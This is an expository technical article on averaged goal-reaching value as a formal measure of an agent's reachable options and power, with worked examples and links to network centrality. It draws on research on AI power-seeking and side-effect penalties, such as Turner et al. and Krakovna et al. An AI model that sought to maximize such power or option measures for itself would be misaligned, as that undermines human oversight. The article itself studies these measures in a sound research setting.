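# Averaged goal-reaching value as a measure of reachable options and formal power

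## Goals, discounting and the value of a state

Averaged goal-reaching value measures how much an agent can still do from its current situation. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn how to behave by trial and error. To calculate the value, we suppose that the agent wants one particular outcome and score, from 0 to 1, how well it would do if it pursued that outcome in the best possible way. We then do the same for every other outcome and take the average. An agent in a locked cell scores lower than one in a corridor of open doors.

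Expressing how much an agent can still do from its current state as a single number is difficult, partly because the things it could do often exclude each other. A traveller at a crossroads can take the north road or the south road, and an observer may not know which one the traveller prefers. The number also depends on what counts as a separate outcome, and on how much a distant outcome weighs against a near one. The definitions of the averaged value's components settle most of these questions, so they come first.

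### States, actions and policies

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

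Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the model with an imaginary run. The agent is in state 65 and has four actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. After one more move it is back in state 65, where it takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and moves to state 44. The model allows the same action in the same state to have different results, as long as the probabilities of those results stay fixed.

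The rewards in that run are separate from the layout of the environment and can be removed. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from what they call a rewardless Markov decision process: finite sets of states and actions, and the transition probabilities, with no indication of which states are good. This is the right starting point for a measure of what an agent can do, because one can try different goals while the layout stays fixed.

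A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, including states the agent may never enter.

### The fork example

A problem with six states shows how these pieces fit together. The agent starts in s0 and must go either left to L, a sealed cell, or right to R, a hub. From R it can step into any of three rooms, a, b or c. All transitions are certain, and once the agent enters the cell or a room, it stays there forever.

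| State | Where the agent can go next | Can the agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | L or R | No |
| L (sealed cell) | L only | Yes |
| R (hub) | a, b or c | No |
| a, b, c (rooms) | the same room only | Yes |

An agent can hold a state if some action keeps it there indefinitely. Turner and colleagues call such a state a "1-cycle", or a "terminal state" if every action keeps the agent there. The cell and the rooms are terminal. From s0 and from R, the agent has to move on at the next step and cannot return to either.

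A policy for the fork consists of a choice between two options at s0 and a choice among three at R, so there are six policies. Three of them go left at s0, and for those the choice at R never matters.

### Discounting

Goals enter the model as rewards. A reward function attaches a number to each state, and the agent collects those numbers as it moves about. Somebody then has to decide how to add them up. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the main possibilities: the total over a fixed number of steps, the average per step in the long run, or a discounted sum

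r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. They mention that one can read it as an interest rate, as "a probability of living another step", or simply as a trick to keep an infinite sum from growing without bound.

The survival interpretation of discounting is the most helpful one for measuring what an agent can still do. Suppose that everything ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent survives one step with probability 0.9, two steps with probability 0.81, and ten steps with probability about 0.35. A distant goal is then worth less because the agent is less likely to survive long enough to reach it.

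The choice of γ can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment in which three actions earn 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 at γ = 0.9, so the second is narrowly best. At γ = 0.2 the first is best, and the third is best if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward without discounting. In the fork, a room two steps away has a weight of 0.81 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.04 at γ = 0.2. Any statement about how much an agent can do therefore depends on the horizon someone chose. All other figures for the fork use γ = 0.9.

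The value of a state under a given policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The optimal value of a state is the largest value that any policy gives it.

### One state as the goal

The simplest goal is a single state. An indicator reward is 1 in the goal state g and 0 everywhere else. Any state can be the goal, so the values form a table indexed by the agent's current state s and the goal g. Researchers call this table a goal-conditioned value function, written V(s,g).

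*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) compares two conventions for when the reward arrives. Under the first, the agent collects 1 at every step it spends in the goal. Under the second, it collects 1 on arrival and the episode effectively ends, so it can collect only once. In the fork, an agent that walks from s0 to room a and stays there earns 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 8.1 under the first convention and 0.81 under the second. If the agent can reach a goal with certainty and stay there, the two values differ only by the fixed factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. This factor does not apply to R, which the agent can only pass through.

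The second convention is the one to use here, because it is about reaching a state and nothing else. Park and colleagues mainly work with it, and so does *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026). Let T be the number of steps until the agent first arrives at g, with T = 0 if it is already there and T infinite if it never arrives. The goal-reaching value is then

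H(s,g) = the largest expected value of γ^T that any policy achieves from s,

where γ to the power of infinity counts as 0. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, an algorithm for learning such values from recorded data, point out what this means under the survival reading. If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, then a policy's value is exactly the probability that it brings the agent to g before the end. H is the best such probability. It is always between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the agent is already at its goal.

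If T has no randomness, the best policy takes the shortest route from s to g, so H(s,g) = γ^d, where d is the number of steps in that route.

Suppose room a is the goal and the agent starts at s0. If it goes left, it enters the cell and never reaches a, so T is infinite and the value is 0. If it goes right, it reaches the hub after one step. Entering b or c from there also gives 0, while entering a gives T = 2 and a value of 0.9². This is the highest value available, so H(s0,a) = 0.81. From L, the agent stays in the cell whatever it does, so T is infinite and H(L,a) = 0.

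In a larger environment nobody would go through the policies one by one. Chowdhury and colleagues give the rule that replaces the search: H(s,g) is 1 if s is the goal, and otherwise it is γ times the expected H of the next state, for whichever action makes that largest. One works backwards from the goal:

- H(a,a) = 1, and H(b,a) = H(c,a) = 0, because the agent cannot leave b or c.
- H(R,a) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, by the step into a.
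- H(s0,a) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, by the step to the right.

For the cell the rule reads H(L,a) = 0.9 × H(L,a), and zero is the only number that equals nine tenths of itself.

So for the single goal of reaching room a, a step to the left at s0 lowers the agent's value from 0.81 to 0, while a step to the right raises it to 0.9. Averaged goal-reaching value, A(s), is the equally weighted mean of H(s,g) over all states g of the environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defined an extra reward for agents that keep future tasks possible, which equals this average up to a scaling factor.

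Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), let a goal be any set of states that together make up a possibly desirable event, not just a single state. Krakovna and colleagues expect single states to cover most of what matters, since one can often break a complex task into simple ones. For example, an agent that has left two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This works because one state of the room can contain both intact vases. From the hub, however, the agent can reach either a or b, each with value 0.9, but has no chance of visiting both. An average over single states does not reflect this unless the description of a state also records where the agent has been.

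### Power as the ability to achieve a range of goals

Turner and colleagues base their use of an average over goals on what they call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They cite a 2019 work by Sattarov for this view. They argue that the optimal value for one reward function measures how well the agent can achieve that goal, so the average over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve a range of goals.

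The word "disposition" comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, alongside its discussion of ability, describes dispositions as the properties that people pick out with words such as "fragile" and "soluble". A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The political theorist Steven Lukes likewise thinks of power as "a potentiality that may never be actualized", in a passage from the Encyclopedia's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). The hub's values fit this view well, since a, b and c all have a value of 0.9 although the agent will enter only one room and forfeit the other two. Mutually exclusive outcomes looked like a difficulty at the crossroads, but they cause no trouble if the thing to measure is a disposition.

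Abizadeh's account of power in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) is even closer to the definition of H. He takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to get what it might want, and he tests for this by asking whether an outcome would occur if the agent favoured it. His test gives a yes or no, whereas H uses a probability. The agent's actual preferences don't matter. His example is John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife but had it anyway. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly describes Heitzig and Potham's measure as combining a person's capabilities over many candidate goals "without asking which goal the human holds".

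One objection to this approach draws on Brian Barry, whom Abizadeh quotes and opposes. Barry wanted to distinguish people who exercise power from those who merely benefit from what others do. In the cell example, if the goal is L itself, then H(L,L) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the agent has no choices left. Barry would presumably not call that power. Abizadeh does accept a passive kind of power, but his cases involve more than this, such as a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he has said a word. A Markov decision process cannot represent the godfather directly, because its transition probabilities depend on what the agent does and not on what it wants. H therefore fully counts outcomes that occur whatever the agent does, but does not count an environment's tendency to adapt to the agent's wishes unasked.

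Another dispute is about whether power over other people is a kind of power to do things. Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, and many theorists have followed him in treating power as power *over* somebody. The fork involves no other people. Some writers, including Lukes in his later work, regard power over others as a special case of the power to do things, and on their view one could add other people's behaviour to the list of goals. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts. If they are right, averaging over goals measures the power to do things but not power over others.

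Three other measures are meant to capture roughly the same thing. POWER, as Turner and colleagues call their measure, averages optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, whereas the averaged goal-reaching value uses one goal state at a time. Empowerment, which comes from information theory, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choices can carry to its future state. Option counts are the simplest of the three. They give the number of different things the agent can do or reach, and they need a rule for when two options count as different. These measures can disagree, and their authors do not regard them as interchangeable. Turner wrote in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that his formalism "seems better than" empowerment for quantifying an agent's power.

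## From rewards for reaching a state to a discounted count

In a deterministic world, where each action in a given state has exactly one result, averaged goal-reaching value reduces to a count of states. The agent scores one point for the state it is in and a fraction of a point for every other state it can reach, with smaller fractions for more distant states.

### From one goal to all of them

As already noted, the best policy for a single goal g takes the shortest route when nothing is random. If d(s,g) is the length of that route from s, or infinite where there is none, then

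H(s,g) = γ^d(s,g).

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the same quantity and call it the reachability of g from s. They wanted to penalize agents for needless damage, so they treated every state as a goal and averaged the losses in reachability. If they had only checked whether the agent could still reach a single reference state, such as the one it started in, an agent that broke one vase would get the same penalty as an agent that broke a hundred, because any irreversible action puts that state out of reach.

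Summing H over all goals gives the discounted count, C(s) = Σ_g γ^d(s,g). Goals at the same distance contribute the same amount, so we can collect them. If n_k is the number of states at distance exactly k from s, then

C(s) = n₀ + n₁γ + n₂γ² + n₃γ³ + … = Σ_k n_k γ^k.

The first term is always 1, since the only state at distance zero is s itself. The sum has at most n terms, because a shortest route never passes through the same state twice. Unreachable states have no finite distance and add nothing.

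The derivation depends on the arrival time T being fixed for each goal and policy. If outcomes are random, H combines the agent's probability of arriving with how soon it arrives, and C is no longer a simple count of states by distance.

In the fork example, at γ = 0.9, the distances give these results:

| State | n₀ | n₁ | n₂ | C(s) | A(s) = C(s)/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23 | 0.872 |
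| R (hub) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 | 0.617 |
| L (sealed cell) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.167 |

The three rooms have the same row as the cell. The start scores highest because the agent can still reach every other state from there. But the agent cannot stay there, and its first move lowers the count to 3.7 or 1.

A state's C is at least 1 and at most 1 + γ(n − 1), which requires every other state to be one step away. For six states the maximum is 5.5, and s0 is close to it. Dividing by n doesn't affect how states compare within one environment, but it does affect comparisons between environments. If we added six unreachable states to the fork, each original state's C would stay the same and its A would halve.

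### The same count with a random amount of time

There is a second way to write the sum, and it is easier to interpret. Let N_k be the number of states within k steps of s, counting s itself. Then

C(s) = (1 − γ)(N₀ + γN₁ + γ²N₂ + …) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k N_k.

To see why, take one state at distance d. It is within k steps for every k ≥ d, so it is counted in N_d, N_{d+1} and all later terms. Its total weight is (1 − γ)(γ^d + γ^{d+1} + …). The geometric series sums to γ^d/(1 − γ), so the total is γ^d, the same weight as before.

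The weights (1 − γ)γ^k are probabilities. Under the survival reading of discounting, the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the agent gets exactly k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. This is a geometric distribution with mean γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 steps at γ = 0.9. With k steps available, the agent could reach any one of N_k states, so C(s) is the expected number of states within reach when the number of steps is drawn from this distribution.

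At the hub, the agent has no steps with probability 0.1 and can reach only the hub itself. With probability 0.9, it has at least one step and can reach four states. This gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7, as before. From the start, it can reach one state with probability 0.1, three with probability 0.09, and all six with probability 0.81, which gives 0.1 + 0.27 + 4.86 = 5.23.

The sizes N_k are also convenient to compute, and the number of nodes at distance exactly k is N_k − N_{k−1}. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall*, build up the sizes for all the nodes of a network at once. They use the fact that the nodes within k + 1 steps of a given node are that node and all nodes within k steps of its direct successors. Their program keeps a small approximate counter for each node instead of a full list of reachable nodes, and they estimate that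 2 TiB of memory would be enough for a hundred billion nodes.

The program has to merge sets because adding the counts can count the same state twice. In the fork, adding works, since 1 + 0.9 × (C(L) + C(R)) = 1 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 5.23, which is C(s0). If we add a door from the cell to room a, C(L) rises to 1.9 and the same rule gives 6.04 for the start. But the true value is still 5.23, because room a was already two steps away and the new door only adds a second route to it. So in general, no rule can compute C(s) from the neighbouring states' counts alone, and the program has to keep track of which states those neighbours can reach.

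### Discount factors near one and near zero

As γ approaches 1, every γ^k approaches 1, so C(s) approaches the number of reachable states. For the fork, the limit is 6 for the start, 4 for the hub and 1 for the cell.

Krakovna and colleagues also allow γ to equal 1 in their definition of reachability. They point out that a penalty based on this version applies only to irreversible changes, whereas a discounted penalty also applies to changes that the agent could undo with some effort. If the agent can undo every move, all n states can reach each other, so each has an undiscounted count of n, whether it is in the middle of the world or at its edge.

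A discount factor slightly below 1 does distinguish them. When γ is close to 1, γ^d is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)d, so

C(s) ≈ (number of reachable states) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the distances to them).

The ranking depends first on the number of reachable states and then, when those numbers are equal, on the total distance. The approximation is already good at γ = 0.9. From the start of the fork, two states are at distance 1 and three are at distance 2, so the distances sum to 8. The formula gives 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, and the exact value is 5.23.

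As γ approaches 0, the terms with γ² and higher powers become negligible and C(s) is close to 1 + γn₁, which counts only the state itself and its direct neighbours. If two states have the same number of neighbours, the one with more states at distance 2 ranks higher. If those numbers are also equal, the one with more states at distance 3 ranks higher.

Whether the hub or the start scores higher also depends on γ. The start scores 1 + 2γ + 3γ² and the hub scores 1 + 3γ. The hub scores higher when γ is below one third, because it has three neighbours and the start has two.

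### When the ranking depends on the discount factor

A larger example also shows this kind of reversal. Suppose a lobby opens onto five dead-end rooms, and a corridor leads to a hall that opens onto eight. The lobby's count is 1 + 5γ and the corridor's is 1 + γ + 8γ². For γ above 0, they are equal only at γ = 0.5, where both are 3.5.

| γ | Lobby | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
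| 0.9 | 5.50 | 8.38 |

The random-time formula explains the crossing point. With exactly one step, the agent can reach six states from the lobby and two from the corridor. With two or more steps, it can reach six from the lobby and ten from the corridor. The lobby is ahead by four in the first case and behind by four in the second, so the discounted counts are equal when the two cases are equally likely. Their probabilities are (1 − γ)γ and γ², which are equal at γ = 0.5.

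Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of γ. If, for every k, one state can reach at least as many states within k steps as another can, its count is at least as high for every γ, since the weights (1 − γ)γ^k are positive. Tsakas (2016), in *On Decay Centrality*, proves this for networks and notes the resemblance to stochastic dominance, a way of comparing lotteries without knowing the gambler's exact preferences. In the fork, both the start and the hub dominate the cell in this sense. Neither dominates the other, because the hub can reach more states within one step but the start can reach more within two.

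Tsakas also gives conditions that settle the order for half the range of γ. Under one of them, a state has a higher count than another for every γ up to 0.5 if it has more direct neighbours and its lead there is at least as large as any gap between them at a greater distance. This works because γ is at least as large as γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … when γ is at most 0.5, so a lead at distance 1 makes up for equally large deficits at every greater distance. The lobby does not meet this condition, since it leads by four at distance 1 but trails by eight at distance 2.

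The ranking of two states can also reverse more than once as γ increases. For example, if one state has 3, 1 and 9 others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another has 1, 10 and 0, then the first count minus the second is γ(2 − 9γ + 9γ²). The first state therefore ranks higher when γ is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and the second ranks higher in between. Cases like this may be uncommon at the top of the ranking. In the vast majority of the random networks that Tsakas simulated, a node with the most direct neighbours ranked first below a single threshold of γ, and a node with the smallest total distance to all others ranked first above it. He suggests 0.5 as a rule of thumb for the threshold.

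### Decay centrality

Tsakas was writing about social and economic networks, where the same sum has been in use since the 1990s. The original source appears to be Jackson and Wolinsky's *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996), a study of which networks form when people choose their own links. In its "connections model", people benefit from communicating with others, directly or through chains of acquaintances, and bear a cost for each direct link. A contact whose shortest path is t links long is worth δ^t times that contact's intrinsic value, where δ is between 0 and 1. If there is no path, t is infinite and the contact is worth nothing. If all costs are zero and all intrinsic values are 1, including each person's value to themselves, a person's utility equals C(s) with δ in place of γ.

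The sum was later named "decay centrality", where centrality is the general term for measures of how well placed a node is in its network. Jackson's textbook chapter *Representing and Measuring Networks* uses this name and says that the sum is just the benefit a node gets in the earlier model. Papers differ on when the measure was proposed. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) credits a 2005 work by Jackson, while *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) cites his 2008 book. All of these define the sum over the *other* nodes, so C(s) is decay centrality plus 1.

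An environment becomes a network if we draw an arrow from each state to every state the agent can enter next. These arrows often run only one way, so the direction of counting matters. Averaged goal-reaching value follows the arrows outward from s, whereas many centrality measures for web pages follow them inward, treating a page as important if other pages lead to it. If we count inward in the fork, room a scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, because both the hub and the start lead there, and the start scores only 1. This score measures how easily agents elsewhere can get to a state, so an agent maximizing it would go straight into one of the rooms.

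Jackson and Wolinsky's network model discounts benefits exponentially with distance, but they remark that their results adapt easily to any benefit that does not increase with distance. One of their alternatives is a sharp cut-off, under which only friends and friends of friends count. For an agent, a cut-off after D steps would give N_D, the undiscounted number of states within D steps.

Bloch and colleagues work out which assumptions lead to the exponential form. They start from the list of how many nodes lie at each distance and impose four requirements on any score computed from it:

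- Symmetry: the names of the nodes make no difference.
- Monotonicity: more nodes at some distance never lower the score.
- Additivity: the score of two lists added together is the sum of their scores.
- Recursivity: the score treats the far part of the list in the same way as the near part, up to a constant factor.

Only a discounted sum satisfies all four axioms. Bloch and colleagues compare this with the way economists discount future consumption, which rests on very similar axioms. They stress that additivity and recursivity are strong conditions and take no position on whether anyone should accept them.

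For averaged goal-reaching value, both conditions follow from the definition. The score is additive because it is an average over goals with equal weights, and it decays exponentially because the chance of surviving each step is constant. Anyone who objects to the result can therefore object to one of these choices, and additivity is perhaps the more questionable. It implies that a hundredth room next to the hub would add exactly as much as the second, whereas a measure that takes the logarithm of the number of options, as empowerment does in deterministic worlds, would increase much less with the hundredth.

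### Closeness centrality and unreachable states

Closeness centrality, an older measure that Alex Bavelas introduced in the late 1940s, uses the distances themselves. A node's score is the reciprocal of the sum of its distances to all other nodes, so a smaller total gives a higher score. Multiplying the score by n − 1 gives the reciprocal of the average distance.

This works well if every node can reach every other. Otherwise, a single unreachable node makes the total infinite and the score zero. From the start of the fork, the distances sum to 8, so closeness is 1/8. From the hub, the agent can't reach the cell or return to the start, so the hub's closeness is zero. The cell's closeness is also zero, so a room with three exits gets the same score as a room with none. This is a serious defect in a measure of what an agent can still do, because irreversible moves are common in decision problems.

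People sometimes repair closeness by leaving unreachable nodes out of the sum. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, warn that this seemingly harmless change strongly favours nodes that are connected to few others. In the fork, the hub's distances now sum to 3, so its closeness is 1/3. It scores higher than the start, although it can reach fewer states and none of them in fewer steps than the start needs to reach its own neighbours. If the cell had a single door to a second sealed cell, its distances would sum to 1 and its closeness would be 1, the highest score in the environment. An agent rewarded for this version of closeness would then go left into the cell and be unable to return.

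Boldi and Vigna prefer harmonic centrality, which sums the reciprocals of the distances, so a reachable node at distance d contributes 1/d and an unreachable node contributes 0.

| State | Closeness | Closeness without unreachable states | Harmonic centrality | C(s) at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3.5 | 5.23 |
| R (hub) | 0 | 0.333 | 3 | 3.7 |
| L (sealed cell) | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 1 |

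Harmonic centrality and the discounted count are both sound because they turn each distance into a contribution that shrinks to zero as the distance grows, before summing. Losing access to a state can therefore never raise either score. Harmonic centrality also equals the average of (C(s) − 1)/γ over all discount factors between 0 and 1, because the integral of γ^(k−1) from γ = 0 to γ = 1 is 1/k. For the start of the fork, (C(s) − 1)/γ is 2 + 3γ, which averages 3.5 over that range.

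## Uncertain outcomes and states the agent cannot hold

If an action can have more than one result, an agent may set out for a goal and end up somewhere else. The arrival time T then varies from run to run, so a single power of γ no longer gives the goal's value. The definition of H needs no change, because it already takes an expected value:

H(s,g) = max over policies of E[γ^T].

Here E is the average over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. Each goal therefore counts according to how reliably and how soon the agent can reach it.

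### Chance and choice

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with a single action, which leads to room x or room y with equal probability. Both rooms are dead ends. Each has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the junction's count is C = 1 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.9. If the agent instead has two actions, one leading to x and the other to y, each room has a value of 0.9 and C rises to 2.8. Counting every state that the agent has some chance of reaching would give 3 in both cases, even though the agent can choose its room only in the second.

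A goal that the agent reaches only by luck still has some goal-reaching value. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which goals an exploring agent should pursue, and makes this point about the method's score, which multiplies the goal-reaching value by a measure of novelty. The score gives less weight to goals that the agent has a small chance of reaching, and rejects a goal only if that chance is zero.

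A goal's value also depends on what happens after a failure. In the coin example, an agent that wanted x and landed in y has no second try. If it stayed at the junction after a failed toss and could toss again, the value v of the goal would satisfy v = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v), which gives v = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches 0.5 with one try and 1 with unlimited tries. Krakovna and colleagues prove in their work on relative reachability that, in general, H approaches the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the goal.

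At lower discount factors, the agent may have to trade certainty for speed. Suppose a rickety bridge leads to the goal in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops the agent into a pit, while a safe detour takes three steps. At γ = 0.9, the bridge is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the detour is slightly better. The bridge becomes better when γ falls below about 0.894.

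The random-time formula for C also stops working in this example. The formula draws the number of steps at random, and knowing that number helps the agent here, although it would make no difference in a deterministic world. An agent that knew it had one or two steps left would take the bridge, and with three or more it would take the detour, so it would succeed with probability 0.171 × 0.8 + 0.729 = 0.866. H is 0.729 because the agent has to commit to a policy without knowing how many steps it has left.

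### Equivalent distances

A value of 0.45 can mean an even chance of arriving at the next step, or certain arrival after seven or eight steps. Any value has an equivalent distance, which is the length of a guaranteed route with the same value. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* computes this distance for deterministic worlds by taking the logarithm of the value to base γ. In random worlds, the same formula gives x an equivalent distance of 7.6 steps with a single toss and 1.9 steps with repeated tosses. C(s) is still a sum of powers of γ, with equivalent distances as the exponents.

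The average number of steps would be a worse choice. With a single toss it is infinite, because half of all runs never reach x. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, point out that distances based simply on arrival times break down when transitions are random, and that earlier proposals violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third place can't be shorter than the direct distance. Equivalent distances obey the rule. An agent at s can always head for some state w first and then go on from w to g, so

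H(s,g) ≥ H(s,w) × H(w,g),

and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of distances.

The value H also gives a lower bound on the probability of arriving soon. Runs that take more than n steps contribute at most γ^(n+1) to the expectation, so the probability of arriving within n steps is at least H − γ^(n+1). Yang and colleagues prove this for both deterministic and random transitions. If H = 0.45 and γ = 0.9, the agent has at least a 24% chance of arriving within 14 steps. This bound is weak for the single toss, where the agent has a 50% chance of arriving at the first step, but calculating it requires no knowledge of the environment beyond H.

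### The goal comes before the policy

H allows the agent a different policy for each goal. Someone names the goal, the agent picks the best policy for it, and C adds up the results. Krakovna and colleagues' algorithm for their future-task reward follows the same order. It draws a task at random and then simulates the optimal policy for that task.

Suppose instead that the agent at the hub must choose one policy to serve all goals at once. If it enters room a, it has reached R after no steps and a after one, which earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but it never reaches b or c. Entering b or c instead, or choosing among the three rooms at random, gives the same total. The best sum a single policy can achieve is therefore 1.9, while the sum of the best values for the separate goals is 3.7.

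| State | Sum of best values, C(s) | Best sum for one policy |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 5.23 | 2.71 |
| R (hub) | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| L (sealed cell) | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the number of states turns both columns into probabilities of success. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the six states, and the process ends with probability 0.1 at each step. An agent at the hub that knows the goal reaches it before the process ends with probability 3.7/6, or about 0.62. If the agent doesn't know the goal, that probability is at best 1.9/6, or about 0.32.

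The agent has to know the goal before its first move. If it learned the goal only after leaving s0, it would do best to go right. The start would contribute 1, the hub 0.9, the three rooms 0.81 each, and the cell nothing. The total would be 4.33 instead of 5.23.

C(s) is therefore not a count, even a discounted one, of the states an agent visits in one trajectory. A single trajectory enters at most one new state per step, so its discounted count never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, but a hub with a hundred rooms has a C of 91.

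### Paying once and paying at every step

Let U(s,g) be the best value of goal g under the other reward convention, in which the agent collects 1 at every step it spends in the goal and not just once on arrival. It is related to H by

U(s,g) = H(s,g) × U(g,g),

so U is H multiplied by what the goal is worth to an agent that is already there.

This follows from splitting a fixed policy's run at T, when the agent first reaches g. The agent receives no reward before T. From T onward, its expected rewards are the same as if it had started in g, except that each comes T steps later and is therefore discounted by a further factor of γ^T. The policy's expected discounted reward from s is therefore E[γ^T] times its expected discounted reward from g. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025) prove this in *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory*,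 which studies how best to flip individual spins on a magnetic lattice to drive the whole lattice to a target configuration. Myers and colleagues prove the same relation in slightly different notation.

Both proofs are about one fixed policy, so extending the formula to the best values requires a single policy that maximizes both factors. An agent that starts in g earns 1 immediately and another 1 each time it returns. Let r be the expected value of γ^(return time), where staying put counts as a return after one step. Its expected discounted total is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), as de Jongh and colleagues also show. To make r large, the agent has to return to g as surely and quickly as possible, and the best policy for reaching g does this from every other state. The action in g itself can be chosen separately to maximize r, because it has no effect on the first arrival. The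 same policy therefore maximizes both factors, and the formula holds for the best values.

The value of a goal from itself depends on how well the agent can stay there or come back:

| Goal | r | U(g,g) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can hold it | 0.9 | 10 |
| The agent can be there at every other step | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| The agent stays with probability 0.5 at each step and can't return | 0.45 | 1.82 |
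| The agent has to leave at once and can't return | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues give an example of the second kind in one of their small environments. The agent can stay in one state indefinitely or step to a neighbouring state, but it must step straight back from the neighbour. It can therefore reach the neighbour easily but spend no more than about half its time there.

For goals that the agent can hold, the two conventions still differ by a fixed factor of ten when transitions are random. *AC-Teach* (2019), which presents a method for learning from several imperfect teachers, considers random worlds in which the agent stays in the goal once it arrives. It finds that every successful run earns a power of γ, divided by 1 − γ, and every other run earns nothing.

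The two conventions are not equivalent for goals that the agent cannot hold. In an appendix on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues present them as equivalent once U is multiplied by 1 − γ, but their proof treats the agent as being in the goal at every step after it arrives. This is correct for the cell and the rooms but not for the hub. From s0, the hub has a goal-reaching value of 0.9, whereas U is 0.9 before rescaling and 0.09 after.

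Yang and colleagues start with a reward at every visit but treat goals as terminal, which removes the difference and leaves E[γ^T]. *GCHR* (2025) describes another method for training goal-reaching agents. It uses a "first-hitting" distribution, which records where the agent first satisfies its goal when several states could satisfy it.

### Visit shares

For a fixed policy, multiplying the value that rewards every step in g by 1 − γ gives the policy's visit share for g, the fraction of discounted time it spends there. Myers and colleagues describe this share as the probability of finding the agent in g at a geometrically distributed future time, which under the survival reading is when the process ends. The largest visit share is therefore the highest probability that the agent is in g when the process ends, while H is the highest probability that it has visited g by then.

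The relation between the conventions also gives a short formula for the distance that Myers and colleagues propose. For each policy, they divide the goal's visit share starting from the goal by its visit share starting from s, and take the logarithm. The distance is the smallest such value over all policies. The ratio is 1/E[γ^T], so the distance is −log H(s,g), which is the equivalent distance in steps multiplied by a constant.

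The visit-share total Z(s) is the sum, over all states, of the largest visit share that any policy from s can give each. As with C, the policy can differ from one state to the next. Each term is H(s,g) times a weight, namely the largest visit share that g can have from itself. The weight is 1 for a state that the agent can hold and 0.1 for a state that it has to leave at once and cannot re-enter. In the fork, s0 and R have the low weight and the other four states have the full weight:

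| State | Terms of Z(s) | Z(s) | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.09 + 3 × 0.81 | 3.52 | 5.23 |
| R (hub) | 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| L (sealed cell) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For s0, the terms are for the start, the cell, the hub and the three rooms, in that order. No weight is greater than 1, so Z cannot exceed C. The two are equal if the agent can hold every state it can reach.

The gap between Z and C does not close as γ approaches 1. A state the agent passes through only once has weight 1 − γ, which goes to zero, so in the limit Z counts only the states in the fork that the agent can hold. Z approaches 4 from the start and 3 from the hub, whereas C approaches 6 and 4. The two measures can also rank the start and the hub differently. Under Z, the start's total is 1 + γ + 2γ² and the hub's is 1 + 2γ, so the hub ranks higher when γ is below one half. Under C, the hub ranks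 higher only when γ is below one third.

### Why the total is never less than 1

An agent is always in exactly one state, so the visit shares of any single policy add up to 1. Turner and colleagues state this without the rescaling, so a policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). For any policy starting from s, the largest available share for each state is at least the share that policy gives it. Adding over all states gives Z(s) ≥ 1.

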